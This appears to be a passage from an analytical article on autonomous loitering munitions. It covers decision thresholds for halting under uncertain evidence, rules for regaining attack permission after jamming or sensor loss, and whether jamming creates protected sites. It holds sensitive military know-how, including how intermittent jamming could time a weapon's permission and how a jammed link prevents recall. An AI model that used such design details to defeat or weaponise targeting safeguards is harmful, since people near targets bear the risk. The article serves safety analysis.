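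Let q be the chance that an engagement is wrong when the check gives no answer, V the value of a correct engagement and H the harm of a wrong one. On average, continuing does more good than harm if

q < V / (V + H)

If a wrong engagement is 100 times as bad as a correct one is good, q, the chance of being wrong, has to be below about 1 in 100. The GPS case is well below this limit. A recogniser with smoke in front of the camera might be wrong 1 time in 5, about 20 times the limit. Decoys and jamming make this worse because they cause missing answers and mistakes at the same time.

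The 1996 argument is also framed in terms of lost weapon effectiveness and doesn't mention people near the target. According to another part of the introduction, a rough quality score for the receiver's position is unsuitable for integrity decisions where safety of life is concerned, but may be "perfectly suitable for integrity decisions regarding unmanned missions." An unmanned aircraft can still kill people on the ground.

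For recognition, stopping by default is usually the better choice, and the legal presumptions about doubtful persons and objects also favour it. One exception is a ship whose defences may have a few seconds to fire at an object skimming the waves at twice the speed of sound. Hardly anything civilian flies like that, so q is low, and a needless halt could get the crew killed. The Pentagon's directive doesn't settle which default to use, because a check that gives no answer hasn't established whether the weapon can stay within its constraints.

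### Getting permission back

If the evidence improves after a halt, for example because a new satellite position arrives or the camera regains a clear view of the vehicle, the software has to determine whether the weapon may attack after all.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, discusses this in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Oktenli's example is a loitering munition that loses its radio link and satellite navigation while smoke and decoys confuse its sensors. Its software correctly removes its permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the track steadies for a few seconds. If the software just reverses the rule that removed the permission, one good reading can restore that permission.

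Oktenli argues that permission should shrink as soon as a required condition fails, and return only after good evidence has lasted for a while, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh approval, or some combination of these. Otherwise permission may repeatedly shrink and return as the evidence hovers around a threshold, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. A household thermostat avoids the same problem by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. ARAIM's reference algorithm similarly keeps an excluded satellite out of the position calculation for at least ten minutes.

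A single good reading is weak evidence that assurance has returned. Suppose, for illustration, that a decoy looks convincing in 1 image out of 10 and the camera takes 30 images a second. If the images were independent, the chance of at least one convincing image within a second would be 96 per cent, and requiring 30 in a row would make an accidental recovery practically impossible. But successive images share most of their errors, so a decoy that looks convincing once may well look convincing for the whole second. A run of convincing images therefore can't replace confirmation from another kind of sensor.

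Oktenli divides the recovery rule into four parts:

1. Before the mission, designers list the evidence that each action requires, from navigating to attacking.
2. They write separate conditions for losing a permission and for regaining it.
3. The weapon ties each restored permission to the evidence behind it, so that the permission lapses if the target track, the navigation solution or the software version changes.
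4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself, for example with pulsed jamming, and record when permission disappears and returns.

Tying permission to evidence also matters for the operator's answer in the earlier example, which arrives about 14 seconds after the camera took the last picture used for the question. In that time, a vehicle moving at ten metres a second travels 140 metres, and another may take its place. The approval should count only if the weapon has tracked the same vehicle without a break.

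Oktenli doesn't specify how long good evidence should last before a weapon regains permission, and argues that this should depend on the weapon and the mission. The time left before impact limits the options. If the munition loses permission 12 seconds before impact and needs 10 seconds of good evidence to regain it, it passes its last chance to stop before the 10 seconds are up. It would have to pull out of the dive, circle and begin again, much as an aircraft does after a missed approach. A weapon that can't circle would lose the target.

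### Would jamming create a sanctuary?

If interference makes a weapon halt, an enemy can protect a site by jamming the area around it. Oktenli calls this the obvious objection, and it is serious because aviation's false-alert budget assumes that nobody triggers alerts on purpose. A defender with a cheap jammer could use up a weapon's entire budget in an afternoon.

Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors and links, and that leaving its permissions unchanged doesn't undo the damage and lets the weapon attack on uncertain evidence. Designers should instead decide in advance what a weapon may still do with degraded evidence. It might lose permission to attack but go on navigating, following the target, relaying data or returning to a set area. It could also keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree. Each permission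 would end only when the evidence for it fails.

The design would also have to withstand intermittent jamming, which can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. If one good reading restores full permission to attack, an enemy can choose when the weapon has that permission by pausing the jamming, for example as a bus drives past.

Withdrawing only some of a munition's permissions when it is jammed reduces the protection an enemy gains from jamming but doesn't eliminate it. If the munition can watch a headquarters but not attack it, commanders would have to send something else or forgo the attack. The protection is greater when more permissions depend on signals the enemy can disrupt. Jamming can easily keep away a munition that needs satellite navigation for every attack, but it is less effective against one that can confirm a fixed target with its camera and inertial sensors.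 Jamming also exposes the jammer to attack, because its transmissions can reveal its position.

A lost radio link needn't stop an attack either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that commanders fix the area, the period and the classes of target in advance, and that a weapon's authority end at those limits whether or not anyone can reach it. Jamming the link would not halt a weapon that was still within its limits and had identified its target with high confidence. But it would stop a commander who learned that the target was a school from recalling the weapon, and the only protection left would be the preset period. With a period of 20 minutes, the weapon could act on an order for up to 20 minutes after its commander tried to cancel it. A shorter period would reduce that danger, but an enemy could then disarm the weapon by jamming the link for that shorter time.
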